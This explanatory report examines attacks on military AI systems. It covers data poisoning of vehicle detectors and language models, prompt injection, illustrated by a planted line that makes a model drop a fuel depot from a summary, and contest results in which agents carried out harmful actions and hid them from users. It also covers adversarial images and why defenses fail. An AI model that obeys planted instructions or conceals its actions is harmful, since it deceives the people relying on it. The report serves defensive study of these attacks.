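In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues tested how well poisoning works against detectors of military vehicles. The team, from the same Dutch organization as Stein and colleagues, collected 1,456 publicly available pictures showing a total of 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. Most of the pictures were taken from the ground rather than from the air.

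The team adapted an attack called BadDet. They pasted a colorful, slightly transparent square into the top-left corner of some training pictures and relabeled the objects in those pictures as military trucks. They then took two detectors that others had trained on general pictures, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, and trained them further on this data. They repeated the test with nine sizes of square, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, probably in 320-pixel pictures.

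The table gives the range of results across the nine sizes. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures performance on clean pictures and falls when a detector misses objects or reports wrong ones. Attack success is the share of attempts in which the detector wrongly reported a military truck in a picture with the square.

| Detector | Training pictures poisoned | F1 score on clean pictures | Attack success |
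| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | None | 94.2 | |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4 to 86.0 | 17.3% to 28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0 to 75.1 | 35.0% to 52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 94.9 | |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9 to 92.2 | 5.2% to 10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9 to 86.1 | 17.3% to 39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6 to 76.7 | 37.1% to 49.5% |

The attack succeeded about half the time at best, and only with 40% of the pictures poisoned. With that much poisoning, the detectors also did so badly on clean pictures that any competent test would have revealed a problem. The original BadDet study reported success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two collections of everyday pictures when 30% of the pictures were poisoned.

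Even the successes may not have come from a backdoor. Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors often mistook other vehicles for military trucks at least as frequently when the square was absent. The detectors seem to have learned from the false labels that cars and tanks are often called trucks, and the square made little difference. The paper concludes that military detectors "are indeed vulnerable" to BadDet, but its results are better evidence that wrong labels damage a detector than that an enemy could switch on a hidden behavior.

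Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an enemy could poison training pictures by attaching physical patches to vehicles or buildings that the other side will photograph. The patches would put the trigger in the pictures, but the attack the team tested also needs false labels, and the other side's staff would normally do the labeling. An enemy might avoid the need for false labels by putting the pattern only on real trucks for months, so that the model learns from correctly labeled pictures to associate it with trucks, and then moving it to tanks. The team did not test this method and used only digital squares as triggers.

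### Finding the poisoned pictures

The team's own detection method, AutoDetect, searches the training pictures for patches before anyone trains a model on them. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The team trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs from COCO, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly.

AutoDetect measures how much a picture differs from its rebuilt version, averages the difference over each 25-by-25-pixel square, and takes the highest average. It flags the picture if this value is unusually high compared with squares from clean pictures. The team suggests setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean squares.

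On the military pictures, AutoDetect scored 0.941 on a measure called AUROC, which means that a randomly chosen poisoned picture would have a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one about 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Another method, PAD, scored 0.902 on the military pictures. AutoDetect did much better than PAD on the two collections of everyday pictures, scoring 0.965 and 0.970.

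These scores are for patches 25 pixels wide, the same size as the squares. On COCO pictures, AutoDetect did no better than guessing with 10-pixel patches (0.503) and hardly better with 15-pixel patches (0.527), because most of each square was still ordinary background. Smaller squares raised the score to 0.831 for 15-pixel patches but only to 0.632 for 10-pixel patches. The 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate at 30% poisoning in Liezenga and colleagues' tests, 39.4%, although they doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter. A picture of a banana with a white border was also harder to detect than the colorful square.

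Half the pictures in these tests were poisoned, which is unlikely in a real collection. Suppose a military has 100,000 training pictures, 250 of them poisoned, and a detection method that flags 90% of the poisoned pictures and 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 225 poisoned pictures and almost 5,000 clean ones. Staff would have to check just over 5,000 pictures instead of 100,000, but they would miss 25 poisoned ones.

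AutoDetect also needs some pictures the defender knows are clean. For the military collection, the team used 99, few enough to check by hand. They did not test whether removing the flagged pictures and retraining would produce a reliable detector.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

A month after the Dutch study, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had usually assumed that an attacker controls a certain share of the training data. The researchers point out that even a small share of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text, and they tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a language model.

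The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (numbers set during training). Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document. Then came a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The team ran each setup three times and varied the amount of text in some, for a total of 72 models.

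The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input, and the model wrote normally otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

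The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it from the poisoning.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, which they planted during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized dataset), made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. With the same number of poisoned examples, that attack succeeded about as often when they were mixed with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

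The study leaves open whether its results hold for today's leading models, which are much larger than any it tested. The gibberish backdoor is about the simplest there is, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to bypass safety measures. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but it found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

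### Whether the result carries over to military data

The Dutch team needed to poison 20% to 40% of its data, and Souly and colleagues only a tiny fraction of a percent, but the Dutch collection was so small that 20% of it was at most 291 pictures, about as many as the 250 documents in the other study. The Dutch result therefore does not show what 291 poisoned pictures would do among 100,000 clean ones. They would do far less damage to ordinary performance, making the attack harder to notice, but the detector might also fail to learn the trigger.

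Text probably gives the attacker an advantage over pictures because a written trigger is identical every time. A patch's appearance on a vehicle changes with distance, angle and light, and RAND's patches failed in the desert partly because of such changes.

Second, a language model learns by predicting the next word, so an enemy who publishes a web page can supply both the trigger and the response that the model should learn. A detector also needs labels and boxes, which somebody else usually adds, so an enemy who parks a painted tank under a drone usually controls only what the image shows.

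The result seems more relevant to armies that use language models to sort intelligence or draft plans, especially if they fine-tune a general model on a small collection of their own data. An enemy could then place the trigger in documents or messages that it expects the other side to collect. But an analyst who received gibberish would know not to rely on it. A model that made a report sound slightly less alarming would be more dangerous, because the error would be harder to notice. Souly and colleagues cite work closer to this, in which Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat chosen words or phrases as negative.

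An enemy would also have to get its documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this is the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. Classified data is harder to reach than the public web, but militaries do not train their models only on classified data.

### Datasets, pretrained models and contractors

According to Liezenga and colleagues, military developers increasingly use public datasets and pretrained models because building everything themselves would take too long or be impossible. Their own Dutch study depended on both. They assume that nobody will inspect every picture in a large public dataset by hand, which is probably true.

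Public text has the same weakness. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. This share is more than 1,600 times the share that the 250 documents made up in the largest model's training text.

A pretrained model may be harder to check than a dataset. AutoDetect needs the training pictures, so it cannot check a model whose developer has not released them. Further training by the buyer might weaken a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

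An attacker could also poison training data by tampering with the software that generates it. When Stein and colleagues retrained their detector on pictures of camouflaged vehicles, they made the pictures with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. There is no evidence that anyone had tampered with Qwen, but a military that worked this way would be relying on a foreign supplier for part of its training data.

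Contractors may already have access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get. NGC2 alone includes more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and the Army has awarded another $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, October 2026). If an enemy had an independent 1% chance of compromising each of 60 vendors in a given year, it would have a 45% chance of compromising at least one. Not every vendor would have access to training data or models, and the Army's scans and monitoring might stop the attack.

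Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an enemy could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this risk less than the risk from the public web. A company that labels pictures for a detector would be especially useful to an enemy because its staff could add both the trigger and the false label. The false labels might also be hard to notice among honest mistakes. If workers accidentally mislabel 1% of 100,000 pictures, 250 false labels would be mixed in with 1,000 mistakes.

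## Hostile text and images given to language models

In a prompt injection attack, an enemy gets hostile instructions to a finished language model, which may follow them as if its user had given them. This is quicker than poisoning the model's training data, which takes effect only in the next version. The US military now uses language models to process large amounts of text, which could contain such instructions.

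### Office work, intelligence and targeting

On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model available, according to the launch announcement from the War Department (2025), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok for Government, from Starshield AI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil. All three handle unclassified work, including sensitive information.

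Most of the stated uses are office work. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) quotes a release saying that ChatGPT Mil is for "planning, policy, logistics and administration". The Department of War expects purchasing staff to use Grok for market research and logisticians to use it to manage supply chains. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that figure to a top Pentagon official.

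The word "planning" could refer to budgets or to battles. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that journalists asked whether staff could use ChatGPT Mil for intelligence analysis or targeting. A Pentagon official replied only that the tools on GenAI.mil were certified for sensitive unclassified information.

In May 2026, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on the separate networks used for classified work. The stated purposes are warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations". The announcement does not name any models or mention targeting.

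Capital Brief, citing unnamed sources of The Washington Post, reported that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven while Maven was identifying and ranking targets for US operations in Iran. Maven also contains other software, so this doesn't establish what Claude did. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a reprinted BBC article, describes Claude's role as analyzing intelligence data.

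The Pentagon has since dropped Claude, after Anthropic insisted on limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both.

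*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by the testing company Vals AI. The study found that whether commercial models would pick targets depended on context they could not check. However, Vals AI varied the user's own request, so the finding is not evidence of an enemy attack.

### How a sentence in a document becomes a command

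An ordinary program keeps its instructions apart from its data. A program that adds up the fuel figures in a file will not obey a sentence in that file, because it only looks there for numbers. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the document as one stream of text. It then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from these probabilities:

P(wₖ | r, q, d, w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

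Here wₖ is the next token, r the developer's rules, q the user's request and d the document. The remaining terms are the tokens the model has already written. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give their rules priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, and any sentence in d can still shift the probabilities.

An attacker therefore needs no gradient and no access to the weights, only a sentence that the model takes for an instruction. Suppose, for example, that Red worries that Blue will capture its paperwork:

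1. A Red clerk writes a truthful report on four fuel depots. North holds 300 tons, South 250, East 300 and West 150. A line at the bottom tells any automated reader to leave East out of its summary. Red's officers read the report themselves and ignore the line.
2. Blue captures the report. An analyst gives it to a language model with 19 other documents and asks for a list of Red's depots and their fuel.
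3. The model follows the line at the bottom. Its summary lists North, South and West, with 700 tons in total.
4. Blue knows that Red burns 100 tons a day. Its commander concludes that Red's vehicles will run dry after seven days and plans an attack for the eighth. On that morning, Red still has 300 tons, enough for three more days.

Every depot in the summary exists and every figure matches the report, so an analyst who checks the summary line by line finds no mistakes. To notice that East is missing, the analyst has to read the report and look for each depot in the summary, but the summary was supposed to make reading the report unnecessary.

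Red could have written a false report instead, but that would have given its own officers the wrong figures. The added line misleads only readers who rely on a model, much as some computed camouflage patterns fool a detector but not a person.

### How often the attacks succeed

The published test closest to the depot example comes from industry. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five language models turn six kinds of invented paperwork, including suppliers' bids, shipping manifests and maintenance notes, into standard forms. The hostile instructions told the models to leave something out, insert a false fact, leak information, break the required format or ignore part of the task.

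The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. In half the trials, however, the hostile text was at the end of the user's own prompt, where an enemy could rarely put it. When the text was hidden in the document, 57.0% of the attacks succeeded.

The attack's success depended most on the model. Three small open models followed the hostile instructions 84% to 90% of the time, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o did so 55.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 10.7%. (The paper gives two different version numbers for Claude Sonnet.) Claude obeyed orders to leave something out only 5% of the time but accepted false facts 45% of the time. GPT-4o accepted false facts every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that an order to change a fact looks like an ordinary correction. Red might therefore do better with a note that East had burned down than with an order to omit it.

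Instructions to omit something succeeded 27% of the time with maintenance work orders and 78% with quality-control reports. Some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes, because the team did not measure the models' accuracy without an attack.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test, which used human attackers. In a public contest with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models worked as agents, so they could use tools, edit code or operate a computer as well as answer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer.

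The contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single turn, because the contestants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for. They could also watch the agent's response and try again, whereas Red would get no such feedback from a captured report.

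But Red can send many documents. If each carries a different attack and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works rises quickly:

| Success rate per document | 1 document | 10 documents | 100 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 8.5% | 8.5% | 59% | more than 99.9% |

Red could also practice on commercial models and hope the attacks transfer to military ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Red doesn't know which model Blue uses, it should therefore practice on the most resistant model available.

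Transfer also makes it less useful to compare summaries from several models. Lopez describes the three models on GenAI.mil as a chance to get a "first, second and third opinion". An analyst who ran the captured report through all three might notice that one summary listed four depots and the others three. But if Red's line had worked on a resistant model, it might well work on the other two, and the three summaries would match.

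Newer models resist these attacks better. In Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were independent trials, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8.

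Cheaper models remain much easier to fool. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks for agents, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. The rate was 41.9% for a small version of Gemini 3.1 and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's success rate on the tasks themselves fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained an attack, so an enemy could disrupt an agent's work even if the agent didn't follow the attack's instructions.

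These figures are weak evidence about the models that the Pentagon now uses. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. The Pentagon has dropped Anthropic, the company with the most published tests. Military versions of the models may also have different safeguards from the public ones.

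Reflection AI, one of the eight suppliers to the classified networks, had Gray Swan test its model Beam against prompt injection. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. If the Pentagon used Beam for secret work, an enemy could practice attacks on an almost exact copy as many times as it liked.

### When the model can act

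A model acting as an agent can send messages or change records before anyone has read anything, whereas a model that just writes summaries can do harm only through the people who read them.

One scenario in the contest resembles the depot example. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One email, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark another email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In a successful attack, the agent does both and gives the user an ordinary-looking list of the other emails. The user could look through the record of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that such records are too long and complex for people to check effectively.

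Suppose that Blue's model can also update a database of Red's depots. If the captured report causes the model to delete East, another analyst who queries the database a week later will find only three depots, even if the model never processes the report again.

An agent's own notes can have the same effect. In a test described in *Bad Memory* (2026), an attacker had put a rule in the files that guide the agent, instructing it always to recommend a certain credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the rule as a probable prompt injection, refused to follow it and warned the user. But it left the user to delete the rule, which therefore remained in later sessions, when the model might be less careful. The version of Grok on GenAI.mil has "persistent projects" and reusable "playbooks", which could also preserve a planted instruction if staff saved hostile text in them, but the Pentagon has not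 described how they work in enough detail to tell.

It is also unclear how much the Pentagon's agents can do. The War Department said in May that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil, and in July its trainers were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. Yet an official told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents", and said that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox. Access may differ between offices. The Pentagon may also be using "agent" to mean a chatbot with saved instructions and files, which could mislead its user but could not delete a database record. An agent on a classified network might be able to do more, since the agreements cover warfighting as well as office work.

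The damage hostile instructions can do depends on how often the model follows them and what it has permission to do. A model that follows one hostile instruction in 200 may be tolerable if an analyst reads its work, but it would be a serious risk if it could redirect fuel trucks on its own.

### Words and hidden patterns in pictures

Many language models also accept pictures, which gives an enemy two more options. The simpler one is to put words in the picture. If Blue scans the captured supply report, the line about East reaches the model as part of an image. Red could also paint "BAKERY" on the roof of a fuel store, hoping that a model describing drone photographs will call the building a bakery. The painted word is a false label rather than an instruction, but it exploits the same weakness, because the model has no reliable way to check whether the words in an image are true.

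The contest tested hostile text in images on agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The text appeared where an attacker might place it, such as in an advertisement or a sidebar. Attacks on these agents succeeded 3.13% of the time overall, compared with 4.82% for agents that used tools through text. But two models were more vulnerable with screenshots: Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2%, compared with 8.9% with tools) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1%, compared with 0.6%). A filter that searches only text files for suspicious instructions would miss this kind of attack.

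The second option is to change the pixels by computation, as in the panda attack. The attacker chooses the answer t that the model should give and looks for an altered picture x′ that makes this sum as large as possible, without changing any pixel by more than ε:

J(x′) = Σ log P(tₖ | x′, q, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

Each term is the model's log-probability for the next token of the chosen answer t, given the picture, the user's question q and the tokens before it. The attacker follows the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. If t is "The road is empty", the model may write that sentence about a photograph of a convoy. RAND's "continue forward" attack used much the same method with sound.

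Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their models' weights secret, so an attacker has to compute the picture on an open model and rely on it also working on the closed one. Researchers have transferred some altered pictures to closed chatbots this way, mainly to make the chatbots describe the wrong object. Pictures meant to make a model obey an order or drop its safety rules have transferred much less reliably.

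Fang and colleagues' repainted vehicles fooled language models as well as detectors. They also belong to the first group, but the changes to them were large and visible. A faint pattern computed for a closed model would also have to still work when photographed, which RAND's patches did not.

Words in screenshots probably transfer between models more easily, because an attack that depends on meaning does not need the second model to have similar weights. The contest's transfer test included 230 attacks on computer-operating agents, and several of the target models were closed. But the published transfer rates combine these attacks with text-only ones, so they do not show how well the screenshot attacks alone transferred.

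### Whether anyone has attacked a military model this way

No attack on a military language model, by prompt injection or altered image, appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence that none has happened. A military that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret, to protect its reputation and avoid telling the enemy what had worked. It might also fail to notice an attack, since the successful ones in the contest usually left no sign in the agent's answer. In the depot example, Blue might discover the error only when Red's vehicles kept moving on the eighth day, and could easily attribute it to a bad estimate of Red's fuel consumption. To trace the error to the model, investigators would need the captured report, the summary and a record of everything else the model had read.

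## Why defenses keep failing

Researchers have proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, and other researchers have defeated most of the ones they studied closely. In 2017, OpenAI gave three reasons why defense is hard. First, there was no good theory of the attacks that a defense has to rule out. Second, a model has to give a good answer for every possible input. Third, each defense tested by then had blocked one kind of attack but left an opening for an attacker who knew about the defense. The lack of a theory is now a smaller problem, at least for very small changes to a picture.

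### Proofs that cover small changes

An attacker looks for the change to a picture that raises a neural network's loss the most. The loss rises and falls irregularly as the picture changes, and mathematicians have few tools for describing where its peaks lie. Without a description of the attacks that succeed, defenders can't prove that a defense stops them all.

Certified defenses avoid this problem. The defender proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, however the attacker finds it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives such a proof for a method that works as follows:

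1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and report the most common answer.
3. From the counts, estimate pA, the probability that the classifier gives this answer on a noisy copy, and pB, the probability of the runner-up. To be safe, use a low estimate for pA and a high one for pB.

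An attacker then cannot change the reported answer without altering the picture by at least

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. R is a distance between pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "tank" and 10% "truck". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

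The proof works because an attack only moves the center of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote can't shift much. In the worst case, a move of length d lowers the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point. In the example, a move of 0.32 leaves "tank" with at least 74% of the vote, down from 90%. A move of 0.64 can lower its share to 50%, and the answer may then change. The values of pA and pB alone are not enough to prove a larger radius.

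A printed patch lies far outside this radius. A color patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 pixel values. If each changes by 0.5, the patched image is √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43, from the original, which is 68 times R. The proof would cover a patch of this size only if it changed each value by less than 0.0074, about two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. To raise R to 43 with the same pA and pB, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation 34 times the whole brightness range, and no classifier could recognize a tank through that much noise.

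Even the faint pattern on the panda may be too large for the guarantee to cover. Changing every value by 0.007 in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, gives a distance of 2.7 from the original. An attack outside the guaranteed radius may still fail, but the defender has no proof that it will.

The method is also slow. It needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model for each picture, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing approach. At 10,000 runs per picture, a drone processing 30 pictures a second would have to run its classifier 300,000 times a second. Because the method estimates probabilities from a sample, it also has a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of certifying a picture that an attacker can alter to fool the classifier. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, which gives a guarantee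 without random sampling.

Researchers continue to improve randomized smoothing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a version in which a second model cleans up the noisy copies before they reach the classifier, which is trained to tolerate that model's errors. The paper reports the best certified accuracy so far on three standard image datasets, but the guarantee still covers only small changes to pixel values.

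Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot anticipated this limit in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. They warned that after a defender proves a model safe within some radius, an attacker may find a change that is large by the defender's measure but leaves the object the same. A camouflage net is one such change. Certification also doesn't prove that the classifier's original answer was right. If the classifier labels a tank under a net as a truck, and does the same on 90% of the noisy copies, the method will certify "truck".

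### Every possible input

A defender can't test every possible input. Even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. If an attacker may change each value of one given picture by at most 8 levels, the number of possible results still has almost 3,800 digits. Testing can give a lower bound on the number of inputs a model fails on, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out, but a defender needs an upper bound.

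Adversarial training deals with this by searching for the worst inputs and putting them into the training data. The developer looks for the weights θ that make this number as small as possible:

ρ(θ) = average over training pictures of [ largest J(θ, x + δ, y) that any allowed change δ can cause ]

As in the fast gradient sign method, J is the loss, x the picture and y its correct label. The training alternates between attack and defense:

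1. Take a batch of training pictures and alter each one in several small steps along the gradient, keeping every pixel value within a fixed limit of the original.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly.
3. Repeat with new pictures. The weights have changed, so the attacks have to be computed again.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a round of adversarial training with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

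Adversarial training also makes models worse at recognizing ordinary pictures. The single-layer tank classifier from the first section shows one way this can happen. It has 1,000 weights with an average size of 0.1, and a picture of a tank scores +0.5. Suppose 100 of the inputs are strong cues, such as the outline of the turret, and contribute 0.3 to this score. The other 900 are weak cues, such as faint textures, and contribute 0.2. An attacker who changes every input by 0.01 can lower the score by 0.1 through the strong cues and by 0.9 through the weak ones.

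Training on attacked pictures therefore pushes the weights of the weak cues toward zero. Without them, the tank scores +0.3, and the attack lowers this only to +0.2, so the classifier still detects it. But in an unaltered picture where a tree hides the turret, the strong cues might add up to −0.1. The weak cues would have raised the score to +0.1, and without them the hardened classifier misses the tank.

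*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures the drawbacks of adversarial training by comparing 186 models trained this way, all from a public leaderboard, with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model for each of three standard tests. "Under attack" means accuracy against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| Test | Largest change to a pixel value | Robust model under attack | Robust model, ordinary pictures | Best undefended model, ordinary pictures |
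| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 of 255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 of 255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The robust model misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best undefended model. This is partly because the best undefended models use stronger designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average.

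The leaderboard does not include the best result on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% under the same kind of attack and the same limit on pixel changes. They trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images.

Whether a robust model's extra errors on ordinary pictures are worth accepting depends on how often an enemy attacks. If an undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when the enemy has altered more than 7% of the pictures, using the CIFAR-10 figures in the table, or 16%, using the ImageNet figures. An enemy would probably alter far fewer, but it would choose the pictures that matter most, such as those of its missile launchers. An army might therefore accept many extra errors on ordinary pictures to avoid a few on these.

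More computing power alone will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. People also score about 90% on the attacked pictures, because the attack changes roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fits. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. The best model Bartoldson's group trained took just over 10²¹ operations and scored 74%. A better training method could make this forecast obsolete, but the best model in Bunzel's comparison scores only about one point higher.

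The scores in the table may also be too high, because AutoAttack isn't tailored to each model. All three of the robust models use MeanSparse, a technique that filters out small variations inside the network. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports a test of an attack aimed at the technique itself. This attack lowered a small model's accuracy more than a standard attack did, although the model still did better with MeanSparse than without it.

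All of these tests use changes that are hard for people to see. Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change the model was trained on. Some of the protection carries over to other kinds, and the billion-parameter model also beat earlier models against small changes measured in two other ways. But training on shifts of 4 or 8 steps in a pixel value does little to prepare a model for white stripes on a truck.

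### Hiding the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient, so an obvious defense is to hide it, which is called gradient masking. OpenAI's post uses a thought experiment to explain why this fails. A classifier that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" gives an attacker useful information, because a tiny change to the picture moves the percentages a little. If the classifier outputs only "airplane", a tiny change doesn't change the answer, and the attacker can't tell which changes lead toward "cat".

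But the classifier still makes the same mistakes. In the tank example, 1,000 small changes lowered the score from +0.5 to −0.5. If the classifier outputs only a label, not its score, an attacker who makes one of these changes sees no effect, but a picture with all 1,000 still scores −0.5, and the classifier still reports no tank. To find that picture, the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did against commercial services, and follows the substitute's gradient instead.

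Defensive distillation, one of the two defenses that OpenAI's post considered significant in 2017, relied on masking. The developer first trains a model on ordinary labels, such as "stop sign", and uses it to give each training picture a set of probabilities, such as 95% stop sign and 5% yield sign. The developer then trains a second model of the same design to reproduce these probabilities. Its output changes more smoothly as the picture changes, so an attacker has less of a gradient to follow. Distilled models resisted quick attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, but they failed against attacks computed on substitute models and slower attacks that refine a picture over many steps.

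OpenAI's researchers found that adversarial training, the other significant defense, could also mask the gradient by accident. Adversarially trained models that resisted direct attacks were often fooled by attacks transferred from another model. That is a warning sign, because a black-box attacker should never do better than one with full knowledge of the model. Later versions that use multi-step attacks in training, like the procedure described above, have held up much better.

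### The record against adaptive attackers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine new defenses from a leading conference, whose designers had all claimed some resistance to attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the better one, by Madry and colleagues, still labeled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

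One explanation is that designers had not tested their defenses against adaptive attackers, who know the defense and plan around it. Almost no designers ran such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 recent defenses they tested. Under attack, most of the defended models were no more accurate than an undefended one. The designers of 12 defenses accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

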